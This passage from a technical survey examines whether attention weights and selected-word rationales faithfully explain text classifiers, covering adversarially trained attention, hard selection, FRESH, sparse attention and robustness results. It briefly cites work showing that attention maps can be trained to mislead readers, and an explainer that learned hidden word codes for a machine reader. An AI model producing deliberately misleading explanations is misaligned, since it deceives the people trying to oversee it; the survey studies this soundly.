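The subscript a marks the new model and b the original. The TVD term penalises predictions that differ from the original's, and the KL term rewards attention weights that differ. The number λ sets how much the difference in weights counts. The new model uses one set of parameters for every text in the dataset, so its attention weights cannot be tuned to each text separately, as they could be in the earlier search.

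For each dataset, the table shows the model with the highest F1 among those whose weights had an average JSD of more than 0.4 from the original.

| Dataset | F1, original model | F1, new model | TVD between predictions | JSD between weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

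Despite its title, *Attention is not not Explanation* reports that on all four datasets, a complete model with very different attention weights classified about as well as the original. Choosing the best of several settings on the test data may have raised the new models' scores slightly, but hardly enough to matter. Wiegreffe and Pinter say this result confirms what Jain and Wallace had suspected for LSTM models on some tasks, and because of it they are cautious about treating attention as a faithful explanation.

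They also varied λ and plotted the change in predictions against the change in weights. Most of the curves rose slowly at first and then steeply. If attention were hard to manipulate, they would have risen steeply at first and then flattened, because even a modest change in the weights would disturb the predictions. On IMDB, raising the JSD from 0.04 to 0.41 increased the TVD by only 0.003, and raising it further to 0.69 added another 0.024. At that point the new model's weights had almost no overlap with the original's, but its F1 was still 0.888.

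Diabetes was more resistant. Its F1 fell to 0.759 at a JSD of 0.49 and to 0.690 at 0.65, and the curve for the positive cases came close to the shape that indicates robust attention. This fits the exception Jain and Wallace found. SST was at the other extreme, since its weights could change almost without limit with no loss in performance.

The per-text search still made manipulation look easier than it is. For a given JSD from the original attention weights, it changed the predictions much less than any of the complete models did. In an IMDB review containing "brilliant and moving performances", the search moved all the weight to one arbitrary word, while the trained model still spread it over several.

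Overwriting the attention weights of a trained classifier tests how much its prediction depends on them. A second model with different weights shows that the data and labels do not determine the weights. But this model has its own encoder, so its weights may differ because it processes the text differently, and it cannot show that the original model's heatmap is wrong.

### Alternative weights as guides

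When Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the simpler classifier the alternative weights, it usually did badly. The table shows its F1 with each kind of weight.

| Weights used by the simpler classifier | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the classifier itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original LSTM model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
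| From the model trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On SST and IMDB, the classifier did far worse with the alternative weights than with equal weights, so the alternative weights must have shifted weight away from useful words. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention weights from ordinary training contain meaningful information about the words that an adversary cannot easily reproduce.

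These alternative weights came from models with a larger λ than those in the previous table, so they were further from the original weights. On IMDB, the model that produced them still had an F1 of 0.905, so the contrast with 0.700 is striking. On Diabetes, the model's own F1 had already dropped to 0.690, so the poor result of 0.503 is less surprising.

On Anaemia, unlike the other datasets, the alternative weights worked as well as the original ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to the data. Most of the summaries are positive, and positive cases tend to contain a few telling words, which makes good weights hard to replace. The new model therefore stayed closer to the original, with a JSD of about 0.58 compared with more than 0.61 on the other datasets, and its weights remained useful. This may be part of the explanation, but the difference in JSD is small. High scores are also easier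 to reach on Anaemia, where labelling every summary positive would give an F1 of 0.78, compared with 0.33 on Diabetes.

Despite the failure on IMDB, the alternative weights could still have been useful in their own model. An LSTM mixes information between words, so its attention layer can give the weight to "and" and still use "brilliant", which the simpler classifier cannot do.

Wen and colleagues found evidence consistent with this account. They trained the same kind of adversarial model on seven datasets and checked whether its largest weights still fell on the vectors with the most information about the output. The rank correlation dropped by at most 0.09, even on AG News, where the JSD between the old and new weights was 0.66. Together, the two experiments suggest that large attention weights can fall on informative vectors even when the words at those positions are uninformative.

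Wen and colleagues could not produce clearly different weights in this way for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Alternative weights may therefore be easy to find only when the task is to classify a single text.

### Training attention to be stable

Hu and colleagues treated instability as a problem that training can fix. In *SEAT* (2022), they replace a classifier's ordinary attention weights w with new weights w̃ that should have three properties:

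- The prediction stays close to the one that the ordinary weights give.
- The k words with the largest weights are mostly the same as before.
- Small changes to the new weights hardly affect the prediction.

The training objective, averaged over texts, has one term for each property:

loss = D₁(y(w̃), y(w)) + λ₂ L(w̃, w) + λ₁ max D₂(y(w̃), y(w̃ + δ))

D₁ and D₂ measure the difference between two predictions. L compares the old and new weights on the top k words of each, because counting the shared words would give no useful gradient for training. For the last term, the method searches for the small change δ that alters the prediction most, then adjusts the weights to reduce its effect.

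In one example, changing "film" to "movie" and "horrible" to "terrible" in the sentence "This film is just plain horrible" switched the prediction of a classifier with ordinary attention from 99.9% negative to 59.2% positive. With the new weights, the prediction remained 98.9% negative and the heatmap barely changed. Hu and colleagues also found that the weights varied less across random seeds in a simple recurrent network.

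Making the attention weights more stable reduced accuracy only slightly, if at all. Across three encoders and four datasets, F1 rose in seven of the twelve comparisons and never fell by more than 0.008. The new weights also scored better than ordinary attention on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which are more direct evidence of faithfulness than stability is.

Stability alone is weak evidence of a good explanation, since equal weights are perfectly stable and explain nothing. The method also preserves the top words of ordinary attention, including any that had no influence on the prediction. Its third property is in some tension with Jain and Wallace's requirement that different weights should lead to a different prediction. Both can hold only if small changes to the weights preserve the prediction and large changes alter it, and Hu and colleagues train only for the first condition.

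### Consequences for faithful and plausible explanations

Another model can match a classifier's predictions with very different attention weights, so critics can conclude that a heatmap and an accurate prediction don't establish that an explanation is faithful. Researchers still draw this lesson from the original experiments. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that observing an attention pattern does not prove it is necessary, and that researchers have to intervene in a model to find out which patterns matter.

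But critics cannot conclude that trained weights are arbitrary. The weights improved a simpler classifier on all four datasets, and predictions for positive Diabetes cases depended heavily on them. Defenders can reasonably say that ordinary attention often finds informative words, and that its faithfulness varies with the task and even the label.

None of these experiments tested whether people found the heatmaps convincing, so neither side can conclude much about plausibility. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) showed that even convincing attention maps can be designed to mislead their readers.

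In *Explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), Wiegreffe and Pinter illustrate the difference between a plausible explanation and a faithful one with a system that predicts rain because it has learned that the god of thunder is angry. Air pressure would be a more plausible explanation, but only the explanation about the god would help a designer correct the system. They warn against a general verdict on attention and advise researchers to run the tests on their own model and task. For a developer, the easiest test to start with is replacing the learned weights with equal ones. If the model works as well with equal weights, there is little reason to show anyone the heatmap.

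## What it costs to predict from selected words alone

Hard selection guarantees that the predictor read only the selected words, but it can make predictions less accurate. The generator may delete evidence that the predictor needs. If a negative review praises the acting and condemns the script, a predictor that receives only the praise will probably get the label wrong. The generator may also keep an informative word but delete its context, such as the "not" in "not good". The yes-or-no choice about each word also makes training difficult, and a poorly trained generator can miss a good selection. Better training can help with this, but it cannot recover information that the selected words don't contain.

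The drop in performance varies widely between tasks. When Jain and colleagues kept 30% of the words in long film reviews, macro F1 fell by 0.01, but it fell by 0.09 when they kept 20% of the words in single sentences from film reviews.

### Training through a yes-or-no choice

Ordinary training calculates how a slight change in each of the network's parameters would change the error. Suppose the generator gives "drags" a 60% chance of staying in, and the random draw keeps it. Raising the chance to 61% would almost always leave the draw unchanged, so the error would stay the same and wouldn't show whether to raise or lower the chance. The average error over all possible selections changes smoothly, but there are too many selections to compute it for a text of normal length. A text of 20 words has about a million, and a review of 145 words has more than 10⁴³.

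Lei and colleagues therefore used REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning that estimates the slope of the average from a few random draws. Write C(z) for the cost of selection z, which is the prediction error plus the penalties, and p(z) for the probability that the generator draws it. The method relies on this identity:

∇ E[C(z)] = E[C(z) ∇ log p(z)]

E stands for the average over the generator's possible draws, and ∇ for the slope with respect to the generator's parameters. Each draw gives one estimate of the slope. The estimates are correct on average, but a single estimate can be far off.

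For example, suppose a text has only one word. The generator gives it a score s and keeps it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−s)). At s = 0 this probability is 0.5, and the slope of log p(z) is 0.5 for "keep" and −0.5 for "delete". If the loss is 0.6 when the word is kept and 0.8 when it is deleted, the true slope of the average loss is −0.05, so training should raise s. Drawing "keep" gives an estimate of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and drawing "delete" gives 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.40. These estimates average −0.05, but they are six and eight times too large in magnitude, and the "keep" draws, half of the total, push the score in the wrong direction. In a real text, the random choices for all the other words also change the loss and add more noise.

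Bastings and colleagues avoid REINFORCE in HardKuma by replacing the yes-or-no draw with a random number that can be exactly 0, exactly 1 or anything in between. For each word, the generator outputs two positive numbers, a and b, and the model then does the following:

1. It draws a number u at random between 0 and 1.
2. It computes k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a), a draw from the Kumaraswamy distribution, after which the method is named.
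3. It stretches the result to run from −0.1 to 1.1, with t = −0.1 + 1.2k.
4. It sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1, and multiplies the word's vector by the result.

With a = b = 0.5, draws of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for u produce 0, 0.575 and 1. The result is exactly 0 about 16% of the time and exactly 1 about 21% of the time. All the randomness comes from u, which doesn't depend on the generator. A small change in a or b therefore usually changes the result smoothly, so the model can train in the ordinary way. The drawback is that a word with a value of 0.575 counts as selected, although the predictor receives it at reduced strength.

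The distribution also gives a formula for the expected number of selected words, so Bastings and colleagues could set a target, such as 40% of the text, instead of trying different penalties until the model selected the right amount. When they used the same targets with yes-or-no draws, training became unstable, and the generator sometimes selected every word.

On SST with five labels, from very negative to very positive, a classifier that read every word reached 47.4% accuracy. With about 40% of the words, HardKuma reached 45.8% and a model trained with REINFORCE reached 42.2%. Switching from REINFORCE to HardKuma thus recovered 3.6 of the 5.2 points lost to hard selection. HardKuma was also more accurate than REINFORCE at every other selection rate tested. Many of the deleted words had neutral sentiment, which helps explain why deleting them did little harm. On beer reviews, HardKuma's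 advantage was largest when the models selected few words, and the full-text model still had the lowest error.

Several later models use a "straight-through" method instead. The predictor receives a true yes-or-no selection, but training computes the slopes as if the values were smooth. Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, use this method and describe a remaining "chicken and egg" problem, in which the generator needs a competent predictor to learn which words matter, and the predictor needs good selections to learn the task. The problem is worse for small networks. Dai and Goebel therefore trained small models both on the labels and to imitate the selections and predictions of a larger hard-selection model. On IMDB reviews, with a target of 10% of the words and ten random seeds, this significantly improved the small models' accuracy. The accuracy lost to hard selection therefore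 depends partly on how capable the networks are.

### FRESH: selecting first and training the predictor afterwards

Jain and colleagues avoided joint training with a three-step method called FRESH, which scores the words with one classifier, selects some of them based on the scores, and trains a second classifier on only the selected words. Both classifiers were versions of BERT, a transformer trained beforehand on large amounts of general text. To score words by attention, they used the weights that connect each word to a marker at the start of the text, whose vector BERT uses for its prediction. Each layer of BERT has several parallel sets of these weights, and they averaged the sets in the second-to-last layer.

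FRESH does not need these scores to be faithful. Suppose the first classifier relies on "waste" to recognise a negative review, but its largest attention weight is on "was". As an explanation of the first classifier, "was" would be wrong. But if FRESH keeps only "was", the second classifier receives no other words, so "was" correctly shows what its prediction is based on, though that prediction will probably be poor. The selected words do not explain the first classifier, so people have to use the second classifier's predictions.

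The table shows macro F1 scores for five tasks. AG News here has four topics. In Evidence Inference, the model uses the abstract of a medical trial to predict how a treatment compared with an alternative. In MultiRC, it uses a passage and a question to predict whether a proposed answer is correct. All the selections are scattered top-k words. The ranges show the lowest and highest scores across random seeds.

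| Dataset | Average length in words | Words kept | Full text | FRESH with attention scores | Joint training with REINFORCE | HardKuma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 17 | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 (0.80–0.82) | 0.74 (0.47–0.84) | 0.59 (0.58–0.61) |
| AG News | 30 | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 (0.90–0.91) | 0.92 (0.90–0.92) | 0.72 (0.19–0.80) |
| Evidence Inference | 349 | 10% | 0.73 | 0.66 (0.64–0.70) | 0.47 (0.38–0.53) | 0.50 (0.38–0.60) |
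| Movies | 728 | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 (0.93–0.95) | 0.87 (0.80–0.91) | not reported |
| MultiRC | 297 | 20% | 0.68 | 0.63 (0.62–0.64) | 0.64 (0.61–0.65) | 0.44 (0.30–0.55) |

With attention scores, FRESH scores between 0.01 and 0.09 lower than the full-text model. The 0.01 loss on Movies is negligible, since it corresponds to about two of the 199 test reviews. Some of the other losses come from the choice of words rather than from deletion. On MultiRC, FRESH reaches 0.67 when it uses gradients and keeps a single span, which is almost the full-text score. But gradients do badly on SST, reaching only 0.68 with scattered words and 0.70 with a span.

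REINFORCE's scores varied widely across seeds. On SST, its worst run scored 0.47, about the same as guessing between two labels, and its best run scored 0.84, higher than any run of FRESH. Joint training could find better words than FRESH did, but it didn't do so reliably.

HardKuma did surprisingly badly, given that it beat REINFORCE in Bastings and colleagues' experiments, but the comparison put it at a disadvantage. To save computing power, Jain and colleagues trained only the top two layers of each BERT model, and they note that replacing deleted words with zeros, as HardKuma does, may harm a transformer trained this way. They also tried 20 settings of the penalties for REINFORCE but kept HardKuma's original settings. Both joint methods tended to select either the whole text or nothing, so Jain and colleagues cut the selections to the required length at test time. The table is therefore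 good evidence of how much accuracy FRESH loses, but weaker evidence that FRESH is better than joint training.

### Whether people can use the selected words

Jain and colleagues also tested whether people could predict the label from the selected words. They took 100 texts each from Movies and MultiRC and showed each selection to three people, who guessed the label and rated the text's readability from 1 to 5. As controls, they used random selections of the same total length, either one continuous span or words scattered through the text. They calculated accuracy from the majority answer.

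| Source of the words | Movies: accuracy | Movies: readability | MultiRC: accuracy | MultiRC: readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 99% | 3.8 | 87% | 4.2 |
| Random, one span | 84% | 3.8 | 65% | 3.5 |
| Random, scattered | 65% | 2.1 | 58% | 2.4 |
| REINFORCE, one span | 88% | 4.2 | 57% | 3.6 |
| REINFORCE, scattered | 84% | 2.9 | 66% | 2.2 |
| FRESH, one span | 92% | 3.9 | 69% | 3.7 |
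| FRESH, scattered | 87% | 3.6 | 65% | 2.5 |

People could already guess the sentiment of 84% of the film reviews from a random span of 30% of the text, about 220 words. FRESH's spans raised this by only eight points. People did much better with FRESH's scattered words than with random ones, 87% compared with 65%, so its scores clearly pick out informative words.

On MultiRC, FRESH's spans were only four points better than random ones, a difference that could easily be chance with 100 texts. People did far better with the sentences that human annotators had chosen. The passages therefore contain short, useful rationales that neither FRESH nor REINFORCE reliably found.

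The readability scores mostly reflect people's preference for continuous text. On the Movies dataset, people rated random spans as readable as human rationales, so a high score doesn't mean that a rationale is informative.

### When reading less improves accuracy

Deleting words can also improve accuracy if it removes distractions. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, tested this on six datasets by giving RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, only the words that people had marked. On four of the six, RoBERTa was more accurate with the marked words alone than with the full text, either straight away or after training on such shortened texts. The marked words worked well for film reviews, MultiRC and FEVER, in which a model checks a claim against a Wikipedia passage, but poorly for SST and for comments that might contain personal attacks.

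This experiment also shows a limitation of the sufficiency score, which counts any loss of confidence in the original prediction as a fault, even when that prediction was wrong. On MultiRC, the model's confidence in its original prediction fell by 0.15 on average when it read only the marked words, yet its accuracy rose.

Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, then tested whether models could learn to make such helpful selections themselves. They used BERT on MultiRC, FEVER and E-SNLI. In E-SNLI, a model judges whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither.

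| What the predictor reads | MultiRC | FEVER | E-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 68.1% | 90.2% | 89.7% |
| Only human-marked words, with no further training | 73.9% | 89.4% | 73.9% |
| Words from a generator trained on labels | 67.2% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| Words from a generator also trained on human marks | 67.0% | 90.7% | 87.8% |
| Full text, with predicted important words tagged | 71.2% | 91.5% | 90.1% |

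On MultiRC, giving the classifier only the words people had selected raised accuracy by almost six points. The classifier had trained only on full texts, so it could not have learned to infer the label from which words people mark. However, the annotators knew the correct label when they chose the words, which no generator does on a new text, so the gain is better read as an upper limit than as a realistic target.

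Training on human selections can produce misleadingly large gains in accuracy. After such training, accuracy on E-SNLI was close to 100%, which Carton and colleagues attribute to the selections revealing the label. Annotators followed instructions that depended on the label, and they marked close to 40% of the words when the second sentence followed from the first but only 16% when the pair was neutral. A model can therefore learn a good deal about the label from the number of marked words, without understanding the words themselves.

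An example from E-SNLI shows how much a model without this extra training can depend on context. A man "sits" on a couch in the first sentence and is "laying" down in the second. Annotators marked only those two words as evidence of a contradiction. A person can see why, but the model lost almost all confidence in its original answer when it received only the two words.

The learned generators captured none of the gain on MultiRC, probably because they missed too many important words. When Carton and colleagues randomly removed words from the human selections, the advantage over the full text disappeared once about 40% were gone. Adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less damage. The generator trained on labels found only 28% of the human-marked words and the one trained on human marks found 53%, both short of the roughly 60% needed. A generator should therefore usually include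 too many words rather than too few. This makes the rationale noisier, so there is a trade-off between noise and accuracy within hard selection itself.

The most accurate model on all three datasets tagged words as important but let the predictor read the whole text. It therefore doesn't guarantee that the prediction depends only on the tagged words, as hard selection does. The same is true of the classifier by Antognini and colleagues that received masks as an extra input.

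### Resistance to distracting text

A generator that deletes irrelevant text might also protect the predictor from misleading sentences. *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (Chen, He et al., 2022) tested this by inserting a sentence that should not affect the answer, such as "The tea looks horrible" in a positive review of a beer's appearance. It compared a BERT model that read the full text with two BERT-based hard-selection models, VIB and SPECTRA. VIB samples its selections during training, while SPECTRA computes them without random draws. The table shows performance before and after the insertion, with the latter averaged over insertions at the start and end of the text. Scores are F1 for SQuAD, where the model has to find the answer to a question in a passage, and accuracy for the other tasks.

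| Task | Full text | VIB | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
| MultiRC | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
| SQuAD | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |
| Beer (appearance) | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
| Hotel (cleanliness) | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |

On four of the five tasks, the hard-selection models lost fewer points under attack than the full-text model, but they often started with lower scores. After the attack, all three models scored about 63% on MultiRC, and the full-text model was still the best on SQuAD. Hard selection gave a clear advantage only on beer reviews and, with VIB, on FEVER.

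On hotel reviews, predicting from selected words alone made the classifier more vulnerable to misleading text. Chen and colleagues found that when they inserted "My car is dirty" or "My car is clean", VIB's generator selected the adjective 98.5% of the time. These adjectives strongly indicate a hotel's cleanliness rating, and the generator did not account for the sentence being about a car. Once the generator has selected the word, the predictor has little other text to outweigh it. In beer reviews, the generator selected the misleading adjective only about 20% of the time.

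The position of the sentence mattered too. On SQuAD, VIB's F1 fell from 77.1 to 40.9 when the sentence came first, but only to 72.1 when it came last.

Training the generator on human rationales almost eliminated the drop in performance on ordinary texts. VIB's score rose from 87.8 to 90.2 on FEVER and from 77.1 to 86.5 on SQuAD, within a point of the full-text model on both. Much of the original loss must therefore have come from poor selections rather than from deletion itself. But this training made the models more vulnerable to the inserted sentences. Chen and colleagues had more success against them by adding random Wikipedia sentences to the training texts and teaching the generator to leave them out. This raised VIB's accuracy on FEVER after an attack from 82.6% to 87.0%, with almost no change on ordinary texts.

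### Recent results and doubts about the training objective

Hard selection still reduced accuracy in 2025. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* compares four hard-selection models with a standard transformer. One task was to identify which of ten hypotheses in invasion biology a scientific abstract addresses. The standard transformer had an F1 of 0.776, and the hard-selection models ranged from 0.618 to 0.753. The gap was smaller on film reviews, where the standard transformer scored 0.965 and the hard-selection models scored 0.930 to 0.955. The paper's own model scored 0.777 and 0.975, avoiding the loss because it classifies from the full text and learns its rationales separately.

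Other researchers suspect the usual training objective is at fault. It rewards the generator for selecting words that help the predictor find the label, which amounts to maximising the mutual information (MMI) between the selection and the label. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Breaking Free from MMI* that the reward for adding words shrinks too early. In their example, a reviewer writes that the food is delicious and that they like it very much. Either statement is enough to identify a positive review, so a generator that has selected one gains little by adding the other.

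Liu and colleagues replaced some of the human-marked words in beer reviews with random words from the same review. Once more than about 60% of the words were human-marked, raising that share further reduced the prediction error only slowly, but the vector that the predictor's encoder produced kept getting longer. They therefore train the generator to maximise the vector's length. Networks tend to produce long vectors for inputs with features they have learned to use and short ones for unfamiliar inputs.

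With a recurrent encoder and about 15% of the words, the new objective raised accuracy from 78.2% to 82.3% for a beer's appearance and from 81.7% to 86.9% for its aroma. With BERT and about 10% of the words, accuracy rose from 91.5% to 93.5% for appearance and from 84.0% to 91.0% for aroma. On hotel reviews, accuracy was already around 97% and improved by less than a percentage point. Several of these differences are no larger than the variation between seeds. The comparisons are also only between hard-selection models, so they show that a better objective can help but not how much of the gap to a full-text classifier remains.

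The objective can also reward the wrong words. In *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) propose an alternative objective that treats words as noise if they accompany a label without being a reason for it. This improved the overlap with human rationales by up to 10.4%. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) shows that joint training can create such correlations even when the original data contain none. If the generator selects a neutral word more often in positive reviews, the predictor can learn to treat that word as a sign of a positive label. This is a milder form of the code based on full stops and commas. Accuracy can stay high while the rationale gets worse, so a small loss of accuracy does not show that hard selection has worked.

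### When the cost is high and when it is negligible

Texts that repeat their evidence can lose most of their words with little effect on prediction. Carton and colleagues measured this by randomly removing words from human rationales. In film reviews, the remaining words stayed sufficient through many removals because many of them supported the same label. In MultiRC and E-SNLI, sufficiency fell quickly because the words depended on one another.

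Repetition helps only if the generator is allowed to keep enough words. SST rationales were also quite redundant, but FRESH kept only three or four words of an average sentence, while the human rationales covered about a third of each text. HardKuma needed about 40% of the words to come close to full-text accuracy. On Movies, FRESH could keep more than 200 words per review, although human rationales averaged 82. Its negligible loss of accuracy there is partly due to this generous limit, and 200 words is long for an explanation.

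Accuracy falls more when the evidence is hard to find, as in question answering. VIB lost about ten points on SQuAD when it learned from answers alone, but less than one when its generator also learned which sentence contained the answer. Human annotation can therefore recover much of the lost accuracy, at least on texts without misleading sentences.

The trade-off claim is based on beer and hotel reviews, which gave different results. Hard selection did not reduce the accuracy of Chen and colleagues' models on beer reviews, but reduced it by at least five points on hotel reviews. Antognini and colleagues also found a substantial loss only on hotel reviews. Even for the same kind of text, a developer cannot assume that the loss will be small without training a comparable full-text classifier.

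## Whether training can clean up attention without losing accuracy

Training can make attention less noisy or bring it closer to what people would mark, usually with little loss of accuracy, but making it more faithful is harder. Researchers have tried forcing most of the weights to zero, keeping the encoder's vectors distinct, using attention to train a hard-selection model, and pushing the weights towards words that people marked. Except in the hard-selection model, the predictor still receives the whole text, so nothing guarantees that the highlighted words account for the prediction.

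### Sparse attention

Sparsemax, which Martins and Astudillo proposed as a replacement for softmax, picks the weights closest to the scores, out of all sets of weights that sum to 1 and contain no negative numbers:

sparsemax(e) = the weights α that minimise Σᵢ (αᵢ − eᵢ)²

The solution is to subtract the same threshold, τ, from every score and replace any negative result with zero. For "the plot drags", with scores of 0.1, 1.0 and 1.5, the calculation goes as follows:

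1. Sort the scores from highest to lowest: 1.5, 1.0, 0.1.
2. Find how many words keep some weight. This is the largest k for which 1 plus k times the k-th score exceeds the sum of the top k scores. For k = 2, 1 + 2 × 1.0 = 3.0, which exceeds 2.5. For k = 3, 1 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.3, which does not exceed 2.6. So two words keep some weight.
3. Compute the threshold from those two scores: τ = (2.5 − 1)/2 = 0.75.
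4. Subtract it. "Drags" gets 0.75, "plot" gets 0.25, and "the" gets 0.

If the top score is at least 1 higher than the next, sparsemax gives that word all the weight.

Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, introduced a family of functions called entmax that includes both softmax and sparsemax. *EntmaxKV* (2026), which concerns text generation with this kind of attention, gives the formula as follows, with a for the setting that controls sparsity:

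αᵢ = max((a − 1)eᵢ − τ, 0)^(1/(a − 1))

Setting a to 2 gives sparsemax, and the weights approach those of softmax as a approaches 1. The usual compromise is a = 1.5.

| Word | Score | Softmax | 1.5-entmax | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0 |
| plot | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| drags | 1.5 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

Treviso and Martins compared these functions in recurrent classifiers, along with two hard-selection models and a linear classifier that ignores word order. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

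| Model | SST | IMDB | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 86.16 | 91.79 | 96.28 | 75.80 |
| 1.5-entmax attention | 86.11 | 91.72 | 96.30 | 75.72 |
| Sparsemax attention | 86.27 | 91.52 | 96.37 | 75.72 |
| Hard selection with yes-or-no draws | 81.99 | 86.99 | 95.68 | 70.12 |
| HardKuma | 84.13 | 91.06 | 96.38 | 74.36 |
| Linear classifier | 82.54 | 88.96 | 95.62 | 68.78 |

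Sparsemax stayed within 0.3 points of softmax on every dataset, although it gave weight to an average of only 2.6 words per text on SST, 13 on IMDB and 24 on Yelp. Hard selection with yes-or-no draws lost more than four points on three of the four datasets, and on SST and IMDB it did worse than the linear classifier. HardKuma lost less. Sparse attention can produce short rationales with little or no loss of accuracy. However, its task is easier than hard selection because its encoder processes every word before the attention layer discards any.

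### Whether other readers can guess the prediction

Treviso and Martins judged the rationales by their communication test, in which a "layperson" tries to predict the classifier's output from a few words. In the main experiment the layperson was the linear classifier, which received five words on SST and ten on the other datasets. The table shows how often its prediction matched the softmax classifier's when the words came from the softmax classifier.

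| How the words were chosen | SST | IMDB | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 69.4% | 67.3% | 92.4% | 58.3% |
| Gradient times input | 79.4% | 86.3% | 96.5% | 70.5% |
| Repeatedly blanking out the word with most attention | 80.1% | 92.2% | 97.3% | 78.7% |
| Largest attention weights | 84.2% | 93.1% | 97.6% | 81.0% |

Attention beat gradients on all four datasets, whereas Serrano and Smith found that gradients usually identified the influential vectors better. One likely reason is that Treviso and Martins ignored the sign of the gradient scores, so a word that counted against the prediction could enter the message. The tests also measure different things, since a word can tell a reader a lot about the label even if the classifier relied on other words. Treviso and Martins treat success in their test as a sign of plausibility.

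The test shows no clear advantage for sparsity. Success rates are comparable only between explanations of the same classifier, so the softmax and sparsemax rates cannot be compared. For the sparsemax classifier, sending all the words with non-zero weights worked about as well as sending the ten with the largest weights (93.2% versus 93.3% on IMDB, and 83.6% versus 82.5% on Yelp). Sparsemax does remove the need to choose in advance how many words to send.

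People gave similar results. Two annotators guessed a classifier's predictions for 200 IMDB reviews from shuffled words. They were right 89% of the time when shown the five words with the largest softmax weights, and 74% when shown five words chosen by gradients. For the sparsemax classifier, they were right 89% of the time with the top five words and 88% with all the selected words, about 13 per review.

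Treviso and Martins also trained an explainer together with a machine layperson. On IMDB, people correctly guessed 97% of the predictions from the explainer's messages, which averaged only 2.7 words. On SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the machine layperson correctly guessed 93.5% of the predictions, but people guessed only 58%. The explainer had apparently learned to send words that helped the machine layperson much more than they helped people, despite measures designed to prevent such codes.

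### Why a weight of zero does not delete a word

Treviso and Martins describe sparse attention as more faithful by construction, since the selection is part of the classifier. But the encoder may already have mixed information from different words before the weights are applied. If sparsemax gives "not" a weight of 0 in "not good", the vector for "good" may still contain the negation. The recurrent encoder's gradient is a sum over all positions, so setting a word's own weight to zero removes only one term.

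*Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021) tested how much this matters on IMDB, SST and the baseball and hockey posts. It compared the attention weights of an LSTM and a small transformer with the gradient-based importance of the words and, separately, of the encoder's output vectors. The table shows the average Kendall's tau on IMDB.

| Encoder and attention | Agreement for words | Agreement for output vectors |
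|---|---|---|
| LSTM, softmax | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| LSTM, sparsemax | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| Transformer, softmax | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Transformer, sparsemax | 0.44 | 0.92 |

Sparse weights identify the important vectors almost perfectly, largely because a vector with zero weight cannot affect the blend and so has no importance by either measure. But agreement between the weights and the importance of the words themselves fell.

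Meister and colleagues also measured how evenly the words influence each vector, from 0 if only one word does to 1 if all contribute equally. With the LSTM on IMDB, the average was 0.71 under softmax and 0.72 under sparsemax, so sparse attention barely changed how widely the influence was spread.

They also suggest that sparsity makes attention less faithful, perhaps because the encoder responds by spreading information over more vectors. The evidence for this is mixed. On IMDB, agreement between attention and word importance declined as they made the weights sparser. But across both encoders, all three datasets and two measures of importance, switching from softmax to sparsemax lowered agreement in seven comparisons and raised it in five. They also write that influence spread over more words as sparsity increased, but the negative correlation they report means the opposite by their own definitions.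 Their results are good evidence that sparsity does not solve the mixing problem, but only weak evidence that it makes the problem worse.

Researchers have since applied sparsity to already-trained language models. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) penalises connections between words while holding the model's original training loss constant, which concentrates the computation for a task in a few parts of the network. The paper says that the result does not completely explain the model's behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, also says that this kind of training makes attention patterns interpretable, and lists the need to fine-tune a trained model as its limitation.

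### Encoders that keep the vectors distinct

If the problem is that the encoder mixes information between words, changing the attention function cannot fix it. Mohankumar and colleagues had found that an LSTM encoder gives the words in a text very similar vectors, so they tried two ways to make the vectors differ. Their "diversity" LSTM adds a penalty to the training objective for the average cosine between each vector and the mean of all the vectors in the text. Their "orthogonal" LSTM removes from each new vector its component along the average of the earlier ones. For example, if the earlier vectors average (1, 0) and the next would be (3, 1), the encoder outputs (0, 1).

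The table shows accuracy on six classification datasets. The last column is for an encoder that handles each word separately.

| Dataset | Ordinary LSTM | Diversity LSTM | Orthogonal LSTM | Separate words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 81.79 | 79.95 | 80.05 | 80.05 |
| IMDB | 89.49 | 88.54 | 88.71 | 88.29 |
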